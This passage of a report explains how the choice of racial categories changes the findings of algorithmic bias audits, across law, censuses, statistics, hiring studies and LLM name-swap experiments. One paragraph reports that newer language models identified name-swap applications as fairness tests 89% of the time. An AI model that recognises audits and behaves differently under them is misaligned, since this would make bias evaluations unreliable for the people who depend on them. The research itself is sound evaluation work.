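States have generally regulated the outcome and left the method open. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, or to use postcodes as a stand-in for those groups. Under California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Neither state tells auditors which racial categories to use or how to treat people who didn't report their race. For an employer that wants one audit for several states, New York City's seven groups are a convenient choice, but the other states' rules don't endorse them.

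### Does the law protect people for the race others see?

All these lists rely, at least in principle, on how people identify themselves, while much discrimination depends on how others see them. *A Missing Race* (Grilo, 2026) examines how American law handles this difference, drawing on federal and state statutes, official guidance and court cases. Among the federal laws Grilo reviewed, only those on hate crimes included "perceived" or "Multiracial" in their wording or guidelines. Most states likewise left perceived race out of their statutes, except those on hate crimes.

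Grilo sorted the court cases by how well the discrimination matched the claimant's own identity, and mismatched claims were the least likely to succeed. The man who sued FedEx over anti-Mexican abuse lost because he was not Mexican. The missing word may not have caused the losses, since mismatched cases may also be harder to prove. A court can also read a ban on discrimination "because of race" to cover mistakes about race. But an explicit mention of such mistakes would spare claimants from having to argue this, and Grilo suggests that legislators add one.

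An audit can therefore comply with Local Law 144 and still miss discrimination. Suppose a recruiter rejects a woman because he takes her for Black, but she ticked "two or more races". The audit will count her rejection in a group that also includes people with one Asian and one White parent, whom the recruiter may have treated quite differently.

### The plan to end employers' race and sex reports

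New York City took its list from the EEO-1, a form that may soon be discontinued. Since 1966 the EEOC has required companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, to file it every year. Companies report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers in ten broad job categories (Greene 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). On 21 July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement and opened a 30-day comment period. The proposal is separate from the commission's plan to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

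The commission argued that the burden of the reports outweighs their value and that its own power to investigate is a more precise tool. It also thinks the numbers do harm. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, told the hearing that the requirement "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination", because a company that sees an imbalance may hire by race to correct it. The concern has some basis, since people do adjust their behavior to improve the figures they have to report. But investigations largely depend on complaints, and an applicant screened out by software usually doesn't know how it treated anyone else. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) notes that the agency itself has used the reports to set priorities and inform some of its investigations. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, voted against the proposal.

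The plan was still not final in mid-November, when Grossi (2026) described it as a proposal in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*. But collection has already faltered. Greene reports that the commission failed to announce the opening of the 2026 reporting cycle in May, two months before the vote.

Ending the reports would remove an outside comparison, though anyone with a company's own applicant data could still calculate an impact ratio. The reports cover roughly 50 million workers, and the commission has published totals by industry and area. Suppose 12% of a region's technicians are Black, but only 3% of one firm's applicants are. The firm's screening tool could treat every applicant equally and have an impact ratio of 1 while its job advertisements failed to reach many Black technicians. Without the regional figure, an auditor would have little reason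 to check the advertisements.

New York City's Local Law 144 defines its categories as the ones federal rules require employers to report. If no such requirement exists, a company could argue that there are no categories left to audit. A court might well treat the old list as still part of the city's law, but the city council could settle the question by listing the seven categories in the law.

### The plan to drop race from the 2030 census

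The second federal withdrawal would go further. In its proposed rule *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), published on 10 September, the Census Bureau argued that the count exists to allot seats in Congress and "should be colorblind". The rule would bar questions on race and ethnicity from the 2030 form. It would also exclude noncitizens without green cards from the count used to allot seats, which is a separate constitutional dispute.

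According to Contreras, the bureau expects a shorter form to get more replies and thinks existing government records reduce the need to ask. Schneider adds that the bureau cited privacy, though that summer the administration had banned the privacy protections the bureau adopted for the 2020 census.

Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the rule, counted 149,928 public comments by the time the comment period closed on 2 November. Contreras cites an outside analysis of the first 52,424 published comments, which found that 86% opposed the proposal. People who comment on a federal docket are not a representative sample of the country, so the 86% figure is weak evidence of public opinion. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) records one comment from 26 senators of both parties, one from 153 House Democrats against the rule, and one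 from 45 House Republicans in favour.

The 2030 form is not yet settled. The bureau must send Congress its list of topics by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions by 1 April 2028. NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) points out that Congress has the final say over the census, that lawsuits are likely, and that a new president could reverse the plan in 2029.

If the rule survives, it will first affect auditors who have to infer race. The surname method depends on census figures for surnames and neighbourhoods, and both would go out of date. In the earlier worked example, a person with a surname held mostly by Black or White people had a 0.78 probability of being Black, given the tract they lived in. Suppose that during the 2030s half of the tract's Black residents leave and everything else stays the same. The Black product halves from 0.0001 to 0.00005 and the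 total falls to 0.0000775, so the correct probability is now 0.645. An auditor who has only the 2020 counts would still use 0.78. These errors would be largest in the neighbourhoods that are changing fastest.

The loss would also affect audits of medical software. Grossi, summarising a commentary by the sociologist Paul Starr, notes that the census supplies the denominators for rates of birth, death and disease, and the benchmark for checking the samples of most government and private surveys. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organisation, told the bureau that it also needs reliable census data to investigate complaints and bring suits on behalf of Latino voters.

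The American Community Survey would still ask about race, and it is the best available substitute. But it samples households instead of counting everyone, so its figures for small groups and small areas are much less certain. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that the bureau could also release less of the survey because of new restrictions on "noise infusion", the practice of slightly altering published figures to protect individuals.

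The census could also take people's race from government records. The bureau already combines these records to determine race, Contreras reports, but has not explained whether they would replace people's own answers in 2030. Civil rights advocates object that this would let officials decide people's race for them. The objection has some force, because justice staff often assign the race in their files. A census built from such records could partly undo the 1960 change that let people report their own race.

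An audit that has applicants' own answers would avoid most of these problems, but it would still have no independent way to check whether the people who answered resemble the surrounding population.

### Permission without a list in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, apart from listed exceptions such as explicit consent. Its preamble adds that the term "racial origin" does not imply that the EU accepts theories of separate human races. Legislators had to name race to protect people from its misuse, even though they denied that it was a fact of nature.

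The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They can hardly do this for race without race labels, so Article 10(5) allowed them to process sensitive data in exceptional cases. The provider has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also secure the labels, limit their reuse, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

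In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the permission into a new Article 4a, which would extend it to companies that only use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI. It also proposed relaxing the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In May 2026 the Council and Parliament agreed on amendments that kept the wider reach but restored strict necessity. The amendments also delayed the main duties for recruitment tools and similar systems until December 2027.

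The permission does not specify which categories to use. Auditors may be able to borrow census categories in some member states but not in others. The ban on passing labels to other parties also hinders outside audits, which may have to take place inside the provider's own systems.

### France, Brazil and India sort people differently

French law has gone furthest in keeping race out of official statistics. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could use objective facts, such as name or geographic origin, but could not rest on ethnic origin or race. Researchers therefore often use the country where someone's parents were born. This works tolerably for the children of immigrants, but it fails for the grandchildren of Algerian immigrants and for a Black woman whose parents were born in Guadeloupe, which is part of France. An audit that used these labels to test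 for racism would compare people by family migration, although an employer reacts to an applicant's face or name and doesn't know where the parents were born.

Brazil's census asks about "colour or race" and offers the categories *branca* (white), *preta* (black), *parda* (brown or mixed), *amarela* (yellow, of East Asian origin) and *indígena* (Indigenous). In 2022 the largest group was *parda*, with 45.3% of the population, followed by *branca* with 43.5%. Public policy often combines *preta* and *parda* into a single Black population, which is then the majority. An audit could reach a different result depending on whether it combines the two.

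Brazil also has an unusual way to deal with disputed labels. Universities and public employers reserve places for Black candidates, who declare their own race, and many of these institutions then have a panel check the declaration. The panel judges physical appearance and disregards ancestry, so it can reject a light-skinned candidate with a Black grandmother and accept a darker sibling. The rationale is that discrimination in Brazil is based on appearance, so the remedy should be too. This makes the label better match the basis for discrimination, but it also gives officials the power to decide a person's race, which American census takers gave up in 1960.

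Indian law is mainly concerned with caste, which people inherit and which often cannot be seen. The government keeps official lists of Scheduled Castes, the groups that other Hindus once treated as untouchable. The lists differ by state, so a family can belong to a Scheduled Caste in one state but not in another. Applicants for reserved jobs or university places prove their membership with a certificate. Only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists can belong to a Scheduled Caste, which excludes Christians and Muslims whose ancestors had the same status.

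India is adding to its categories while the United States proposes to remove some. India's next census is due to record everyone's caste in early 2027, for the first time since 1931. A recruitment tool could use surnames or villages to favour some castes over others, and an auditor with Indian data could test for this. A Local Law 144 audit in New York would miss this bias, because the city's list puts all of these applicants in a single category, Asian.

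## How much do an audit's findings change with the categories chosen?

An auditor can turn a failing result into a passing one by changing only the race categories. Take the employer whose screening tool selected 160 of 400 White applicants and 60 of 200 Black applicants, giving an impact ratio of 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. Suppose 60 people who are Black and another race also applied, and the tool selected 24 of them. If the auditor counts these 60 as a separate group, as New York City's hiring law requires, the Black impact ratio stays at 0.75. If the auditor counts them as Black, the Black selection rate becomes 84 ÷ 260, or 32.3%, the impact ratio rises to 0.81, and the tool passes.

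Neither way of counting is always stricter. If the tool had selected only 12 of the 60, counting all 60 as Black would have lowered the ratio to 0.69. An auditor who sees the data before choosing a rule can therefore choose the one that gives the result they prefer.

A significance test gives some protection against this. The usual one divides the gap between two selection rates by the size of gap that chance would typically produce:

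z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the tool treated the groups alike, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. In the example, z is 2.40 if the auditor counts the 60 separately and 2.00 if the auditor counts them as Black. The gap is still statistically significant after the merger, but barely. An auditor who used only the four-fifths rule would have missed it.

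### Detail costs certainty

A broad category can also hide a low selection rate for a group within it. Suppose a tool selects 38% of White applicants and 35% of 1,000 Asian applicants. The impact ratio for Asian applicants is 0.92, which passes comfortably. But 200 of the Asian applicants are Hmong, and the tool selects only 30 of them. Their rate is 15%, and their ratio to the White rate is 0.39.

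The other 800 Asian applicants have a selection rate of 40%, higher than the White rate. Splitting the category makes them the most selected group, which lowers the Hmong ratio slightly further, to 0.38. Splitting one category can therefore change the ratios of all the others.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap this large. The standard error of a selection rate, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

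standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of applicants)

For the 200 Hmong applicants, the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 20%. Even a rate of 20% would be about half the White rate. For all 1,000 Asian applicants, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points.

If three of 20 Hmong applicants were selected, the rate would again be 15%, but the interval would run from about 5%, which would mean severe bias, to 36%, which would mean almost none. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the group's size, so it is twice as wide for a group a quarter as large.

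Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 groups that the tool treats fairly, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold for each falls to 0.25%, which makes real bias against a small group harder to detect.

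Medical datasets often include too few patients from some racial groups to measure a model's accuracy for them precisely. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) tested models that interpret heart ultrasound data. One model appeared to do better on White patients than on Black or Asian patients, but the estimates were very uncertain. The confidence intervals for balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people with and without a condition, were 21 points wide for White patients and 67 to 100 points wide for the other groups. A 100-point interval includes every possible accuracy from 0% to 100%.

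### Which categories do fairness researchers use?

The choice of categories causes more trouble because researchers make it in different ways. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined 60 papers that mentioned race, published from 2018 to 2020 at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Of these, 24 did not set out racial categories, and 12 left them abstract for users of the method to fill in. The other 24 named specific categories, using 14 different schemes between them.

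Eleven papers compared only Black and White people. Eight used more than two races, with nine different lists among them. None of the 24 papers used exactly the US census categories. Four papers changed categories between analyses, and only one explained why.

Only 9 of the 24 papers gave any reason for their categories, and several of the reasons were practical. Some methods could handle only two groups, and some researchers kept the categories that came with their data. One of the 60 papers had no sensitive data such as race, so it used the first yes-or-no column in the dataset as a stand-in. That substitution is a clear example of a practice Hanna and colleagues had already objected to, in which fairness methods treat groups as interchangeable.

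Only three of the 24 papers disclosed how they handled multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" category, one put them under "other" and one removed them. Readers of the other 21 papers can't tell whether a different rule would have changed the results, as it changed the hiring tool's result from 0.75 to 0.81.

These counts rely on a single researcher's classification of papers from the early years of one conference, and current practice may be better. Abdu and colleagues accept that different problems can call for different groups. The variety becomes a problem when papers don't explain their choice, because readers then can't tell whether it was sensible or just convenient.

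### What do broad labels hide in a hospital?

A Boston hospital has provided real data of the kind imagined in the invented Hmong example. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) uses records of 418,000 emergency visits by 201,000 patients. Patients could choose a broad label, such as "Asian", or a more specific one, such as "Asian - Chinese", so the researchers could compare four broad groups with 26 narrower ones.

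The researchers tested five scores that predict whether a patient will need a hospital bed, will die or need intensive care, or will return within three days. Two were existing clinical formulas and three were models the team trained. The researchers measured false positives, false negatives and two kinds of ranking accuracy. Performance often varied more within a broad group than between groups.

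Brazilian patients, whom the scheme classified as White, got significantly worse predictions than White patients overall for all three outcomes. When predicting hospital admission, the model did worse for Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients overall, and better for Salvadorans. For every outcome the trained models predicted, each broad group contained at least one narrower group with a significantly different false positive rate. These differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

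Some of the narrower groups were very small. The 779 visits by Cuban patients came from only 250 people, and there were 500 Korean patients. Results for small groups vary more by chance, so the significance tests are better evidence than the comparison of spreads. The finer scheme also added little information about most White and Black patients, because 92% of White patients and 83% of Black patients gave only the broad label.

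Unequal error rates also do not show that a score is unfair to Brazilians or Koreans, because the narrower groups differed in their symptoms and, like the defendants in the COMPAS data, in their base rates. But Movva and colleagues did establish that similar results for "Asian" and "White" patients are poor evidence that a score works equally well for everyone under those labels.

Adding categories moves the boundaries between groups without making them more natural. The finer list offered both "Colombian" and "South American", so two brothers from Bogotá could have ended up in different groups. The Boston scheme put all the Brazilian patients under White, whereas Brazil's census would divide them by colour.

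Another approach is to have software find groups without using the recorded categories. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) did this with chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions, grouping the images by visual features that a model had learned. Performance differed more between these groups than between groups based on recorded information such as sex. The method could reveal poor performance for people in groups that forms don't list. But the images in a group might be alike because they came from the same scanner, which may have no connection to race, so the method can supplement a test for racial disparities but not replace it.

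### The same name can cover different people

Category choices can affect a system before anyone audits it. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, trained simple models on the COMPAS data to predict which defendants would reoffend. No model used race as an input, and the models differed only in which groups of defendants were in their training data. A developer could describe a dataset as "White and non-White" whether the second group contained only Hispanic defendants or everyone who wasn't White.

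| Defendants in the training data | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, White | Gap in points | Accuracy, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 39.7% | 15.2% | 24.5 | 67.8% |
| Black and White | 41.0% | 15.6% | 25.4 | 67.9% |
| White, Hispanic and Other | 35.1% | 14.4% | 20.7 | 68.0% |
| White and Hispanic | 34.8% | 12.3% | 22.5 | 67.7% |
| Black and Hispanic | 41.6% | 16.9% | 24.7 | 67.4% |

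The false positive rate for Black defendants ranged from 34.8% to 41.6%, depending on the choice of training groups. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have thought the choice harmless. The gap between Black and White defendants varied by almost five percentage points but never fell below 20. On this evidence, the choice of training groups affects the size of the disparity but not whether it exists.

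The results for smaller groups are less reliable. Among Hispanic defendants who reoffended, the share that the models correctly identified ranged from 35.6% to 46.7%. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 45 such defendants. If so, the lowest and highest results differ by just five people. All the models were 100% accurate for Asian and Native American defendants, almost certainly because the test set contained very few of them.

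The same label can also mean different things in different datasets. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) compared collections of face photographs by training software to learn how race was labelled in each one. According to Mickel's summary, the labelling was inconsistent across collections with similar category names, even when the collections came from similar cultures. A face recognition system could therefore pass an audit on one collection and fail on another with the same list of races.

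The problem is worse when a dataset is used in another country. Mickel imagines developers who build a dataset using the Australian meaning of "Black", which refers to Aboriginal people, without documenting that definition. An American team could then use the dataset to test how a system treats Black people, even though it includes no African Americans.

### Is there a best measure of race?

The scheme that best captures inequality may not suit every audit. *So What "Should" We Use?* (Howell and Emerson, 2017) compared five measures of race by how well they reflected inequality in income, education and self-rated health. Skin tone was the least effective, according to *Measuring Race to Measure Inequality*, a summary of the study in Contexts. That is a reason to be cautious about using skin tone in an audit of lending or hiring, though it could still be the right measure for testing a camera.

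A much larger comparison appeared in July 2026. Williams-Baron and Saperstein (2026), in *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, used an American survey that has followed 12,686 people since 1979, when they were aged 14 to 22. The survey contains four measures of race:

- a three-way label (Black, Hispanic or neither) from a screening interview in 1978
- people's own account of their origins in 1979, with 28 options on the list
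- their answers to census-style questions in 2002
- the interviewers' impressions, recorded in 17 rounds of the survey

The researchers turned these into 29 versions by merging and splitting categories in different ways. They then tested how well each version accounted for wages, salary, unemployment, depression and school discipline, separately for men and women. Their main yardstick was the Akaike information criterion:

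AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

L measures how well the model fits the data, and k is the number of quantities it has to estimate. A lower score is better. Each extra racial category adds a penalty of 2, so it improves the score only if the better fit lowers it by more than 2. The penalty is a way to weigh the same trade-off between detail and certainty.

The best measure of race varied by outcome and between men and women. The screening label, which the survey's own guide recommends, was never the best. Some of its rules were strange, such as an instruction to code people of Filipino descent as Hispanic. Many researchers also renamed its "non-Black, non-Hispanic" category "White".

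Two common shortcuts, grouping all multiracial people together and grouping all Hispanic people together whatever their race, rarely gave the best fit in a survey of wages and depression. New York City's hiring law requires both. This doesn't prove that the city's audits miss discrimination, because the survey didn't test software. But it makes the city's categories look like a compromise for administrative convenience rather than categories especially suited to revealing inequality.

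Williams-Baron and Saperstein warn against choosing a measure by fit alone, and this warning applies even more strongly to auditors. The best-fitting scheme tends to be the one that makes racial differences look largest. An auditor who tried all 29 versions and reported only the largest gap would exaggerate the disparity, while a company that reported only the smallest would hide it. Auditors have to choose a scheme based on how the suspected harm works, just as they do when choosing between self-classified and observed race.

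### How a hiring tool passed overall and failed job by job

An audit can also hide a disparity without merging any racial groups, by merging jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With made-up numbers, it might look like this:

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
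|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and the combined figures show perfect equality.

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained about 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, which screens applicants by having them play online games. The applications date from 2018 to 2022 and cover 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's current employees from other people who had played the games, then used the model to decide which applicants to recommend.

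Across all the applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, so every group passed. The company's researchers had published a similar result in 2023.

Bommasani and colleagues then kept the same racial categories and tested each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data to test for Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) had an adverse impact. Those 82 positions received about 40,000 applications from Black applicants, 26% of all applications from that group. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of testable positions had an adverse impact, and those positions received 115,000 applications from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups for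 these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

Pooling results across positions and employers hid the problem. In the published results, this looks more like dilution than opposite biases cancelling out, because White applicants faced an adverse impact in only 0.5% of positions. The failing positions were mostly masked by a much larger number that passed. The warehouse example suggests cancellation, however, and Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said this was roughly what they found. Even pooling by type of occupation hid the failing positions, except in architecture and engineering, where the ratios were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

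Testing each position separately leaves fewer applicants in each test, as splitting racial groups does. More than half of the 1,746 positions had too few applicants with a known race to be tested for Black applicants. Because hundreds of tests can produce many false alarms, the researchers used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, 136 positions would have failed for Black applicants instead of 82, and 46 would have failed for Hispanic applicants instead of 6. Whether there is a finding for Hispanic applicants therefore depends largely on the choice of correction.

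The race labels are also a weakness. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made them undercount the harm. They probably did undercount the applications affected, but their percentages could be too high or too low. The company also asked applicants worldwide to choose from American racial categories. Only 16% said they lived in the United States, 7% said India and more than half gave no country. "Asian" in this study therefore covers both members of a minority in Chicago and members of the majority in Mumbai, and the four-fifths rule has no legal force in India.

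Nor could the researchers tell whether the models predicted job performance, so their results don't establish that any employer broke the law.

The trade press reported the study as a warning about the audits companies buy, as in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. The study showed how an audit under New York City's Local Law 144 could give a false pass, but it didn't document a case. The tool passed the study's pooled analysis, which used data that end before the city began enforcing the law. The city lets a vendor give the auditor historical data from several employers, and its example calculation appears to merge all of it, so an employer could publish a passing ratio that came mostly from other companies' jobs.

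Vendors may also face legal exposure, although Bana told Dunham that it sits with the employer rather than the vendor. A federal judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law, in a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker who says companies using Workday's software turned him down for more than 100 positions.

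## Can an audit show that race caused an outcome?

When a screening tool selects Black applicants at a lower rate than White applicants, the two groups may also differ in education, experience or where they live. Selection rates alone can't show whether the tool reacted to race or to one of these differences. A matched test is meant to isolate race by comparing applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's race, usually a name.

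### Identical résumés, different names

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They usually answered each advertisement with two stronger and two weaker résumés. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the White-named applicants and 6.45% of the Black-named ones, an impact ratio of 0.67. White-named applicants got 50% more callbacks, about the same benefit as eight extra years of experience.

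The résumés got their names at random, so the two sets of applicants were equally qualified on average, and the names must explain the gap. But the experiment can't show which applicants lost an interview because of their names. For 83% of the advertisements, nobody got a call. Among the rest, 111 employers favoured the White-named applicants and 46 favoured the Black-named ones, and some of those choices would have come from chance or from differences between the résumés.

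### What else does a name signal?

Bertrand and Mullainathan found names in Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but not widely recognised as Black names. Even so, they acknowledged in a footnote that their results are technically about "the racial soundingness of names". Some employers may not notice a name, and many Black Americans don't have one that sounds Black.

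Names also carry information about class. Among girls born in Massachusetts from 1970 to 1986, 83.9% of White girls and 70.2% of Black girls had mothers who had finished high school, a gap of 14 percentage points. Among girls with the names used in the experiment, the figures were 91.7% and 61.0%, a gap of 31 points. So the names exaggerated the difference in background between Black and White applicants.

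Employers might have been reacting to that difference in background, but the other results don't fit this explanation well. Résumés with the name Aisha got callbacks 2.2% of the time and those with the name Latoya 8.4%, although mothers of girls named Aisha were more likely to have finished high school. Callbacks did not rise with mothers' education in any of the four groups of names (Black and White, male and female). This evidence is weak on its own, because each woman's name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each man's on fewer. But a good address also helped Black-named applicants no more than White-named ones, and it should have helped them more if employers were mainly worried about a deprived background.

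### Name swaps on language models

Auditors can run the same test on software far more cheaply. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models to act as hiring managers for 6,006 real American job postings. For each posting they made four pairs of candidate profiles, identical except for the name, and asked the model to answer yes or no to each candidate. Only the pairs with one yes and one no affect the result:

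gap = (pairs with yes only for the White name − pairs with yes only for the Black name) ÷ all pairs

For GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, the gap was (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. All the later models either had no statistically significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their evidence for the older generation comes from one model.

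Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used invented job and loan applications, along with emergency medical cases, again changing only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first made about as much difference as any racial contrast. When the four applications differed only in name and the models were asked what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. To get usable rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran had to hide the racial contrast among applications of varying quality.

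A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so auditors need to know how often this happens before they attribute a difference to a name. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, measured this instability alongside the effects of race and sex. In their larger study, which covered 17 models in 24 configurations, none of 1,386 comparisons between patients remained statistically significant after correction. The choice of model and settings had a much larger effect. Depending on that choice, the same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Young and Matthews warn that these results don't prove there is no bias. Their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

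Names may be a particularly weak way to tell a language model someone's race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared names, African American dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements such as "User is a Black male" as cues in requests to three models for medical, legal and salary advice. When they asked GPT-5.2 to guess users' race, it identified Black users 9% to 36% of the time from names, depending on the list of names, and 99% of the time from explicit statements. A name test may therefore find no gap only because the model didn't connect the names with race.

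The choice of cue could also reverse the result. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the model favoured Black users with at least one cue and White users with another, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. If all these cues stand for the same thing, it is hard to say what effect "race" had.

### The argument that race can't be a cause

Some philosophers and legal scholars think this difficulty goes beyond the choice of cue. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, state the argument, which they go on to reject, roughly as follows:

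1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if someone treats her worse than others and her race causes this.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is separable from the other variables, so that one could change race alone and trace the effects.
3. Race is a social construction, so it is not separable in this way.
4. Causal models therefore can't represent racial discrimination.

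The first premise matches how courts often talk. In a 2020 ruling on sex discrimination, the US Supreme Court told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". According to Phenomenal World (2019), an online publication, the computer scientist Judea Pearl bases his account of discrimination on a similar test from an employment case. The question in that test is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

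The second premise, called modularity, is that one thing can cause another only if the two are separable. Suppose someone trains a bird to peck at red objects. We can paint an object blue without directly changing the bird's behaviour, then watch whether it still pecks, so we can ask whether the colour causes the pecking. But we can't change an object from red to blue while keeping it crimson, because being crimson is one way of being red. It therefore makes no sense to say that the object's redness caused it to be crimson.

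According to the third premise, the relation between race and names, schools and neighbourhoods is more like the relation between red and crimson than the one between red and pecking. This depends on a "thick" theory of construction, on which social facts are part of what makes someone a member of a race. If the name Jamal is part of what it means socially to be Black, nobody can change an applicant's race and keep everything else the same, because some of what is kept the same is part of his race. A similar problem arises if a test of sex discrimination sends a man and a woman to the same job interview, both in skirts and makeup. Their clothes are identical, but the employer is comparing a conventionally dressed woman with an unconventionally dressed man.

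Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, and Lily Hu, a philosopher, developed this objection. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann argued that "discrimination" is a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. On this view, we can't tell whether an action was discriminatory just by measuring what would have happened to someone of another race. We also need an account of the social practices that make up the racial categories and a moral theory of what fair treatment requires. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the argument to algorithms in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020).

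In machine learning, the main target is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. It requires a system to make the same prediction about a person as it would have made if the person had belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ with race set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with race set to b = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the prediction, A is the person's actual race and X is everything else recorded about them. Suppose a law school uses software to predict applicants' first-year grades. To apply the formula to a Black applicant, the software's designers must decide whether a White version of her would have had the same college grades and test scores. That depends on how they think race is related to schooling, which the formula doesn't specify. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, suspect that the method makes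 sense only if race is a biological attribute. This seems too strong, since several replies to the separability argument don't treat race as biological. Their practical advice is more persuasive. They recommend that designers state what they take race to be and justify holding everything else about the person fixed.

### Can software act on race without a race variable?

Hu also offers an alternative to causal tests. Suppose a lender's software has no information about race but rejects applicants from a poor, segregated postcode. Did it reject them because of their race, or because of something that merely correlates with race? The usual approach is to diagram the routes by which race could affect the decision and decide which are unfair. But as Phenomenal World points out, that method still begins by switching a person's race from Black to White.

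Hu (2024), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, argues that belonging to a race means occupying a certain social position because of particular bodily traits, and that a set of statistical regularities marks out this position. On this view, if living in segregated, poorer neighbourhoods is one of the regularities that make up being Black in America, then a lender that acts on it is acting on race, and there is no further question of whether race caused the rejection through the postcode.

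On this view, it is hard to decide which regularities make up race and which only accompany it. If low inherited wealth counts as part of race, a bank that considers savings is acting on race whenever it turns down a poor Black applicant. The decision isn't necessarily wrongful, but the dispute is then over whether race's role was justified rather than whether it had one, and auditors can't settle that by measuring selection rates or swapping names.

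### Perceptions, parts and signals

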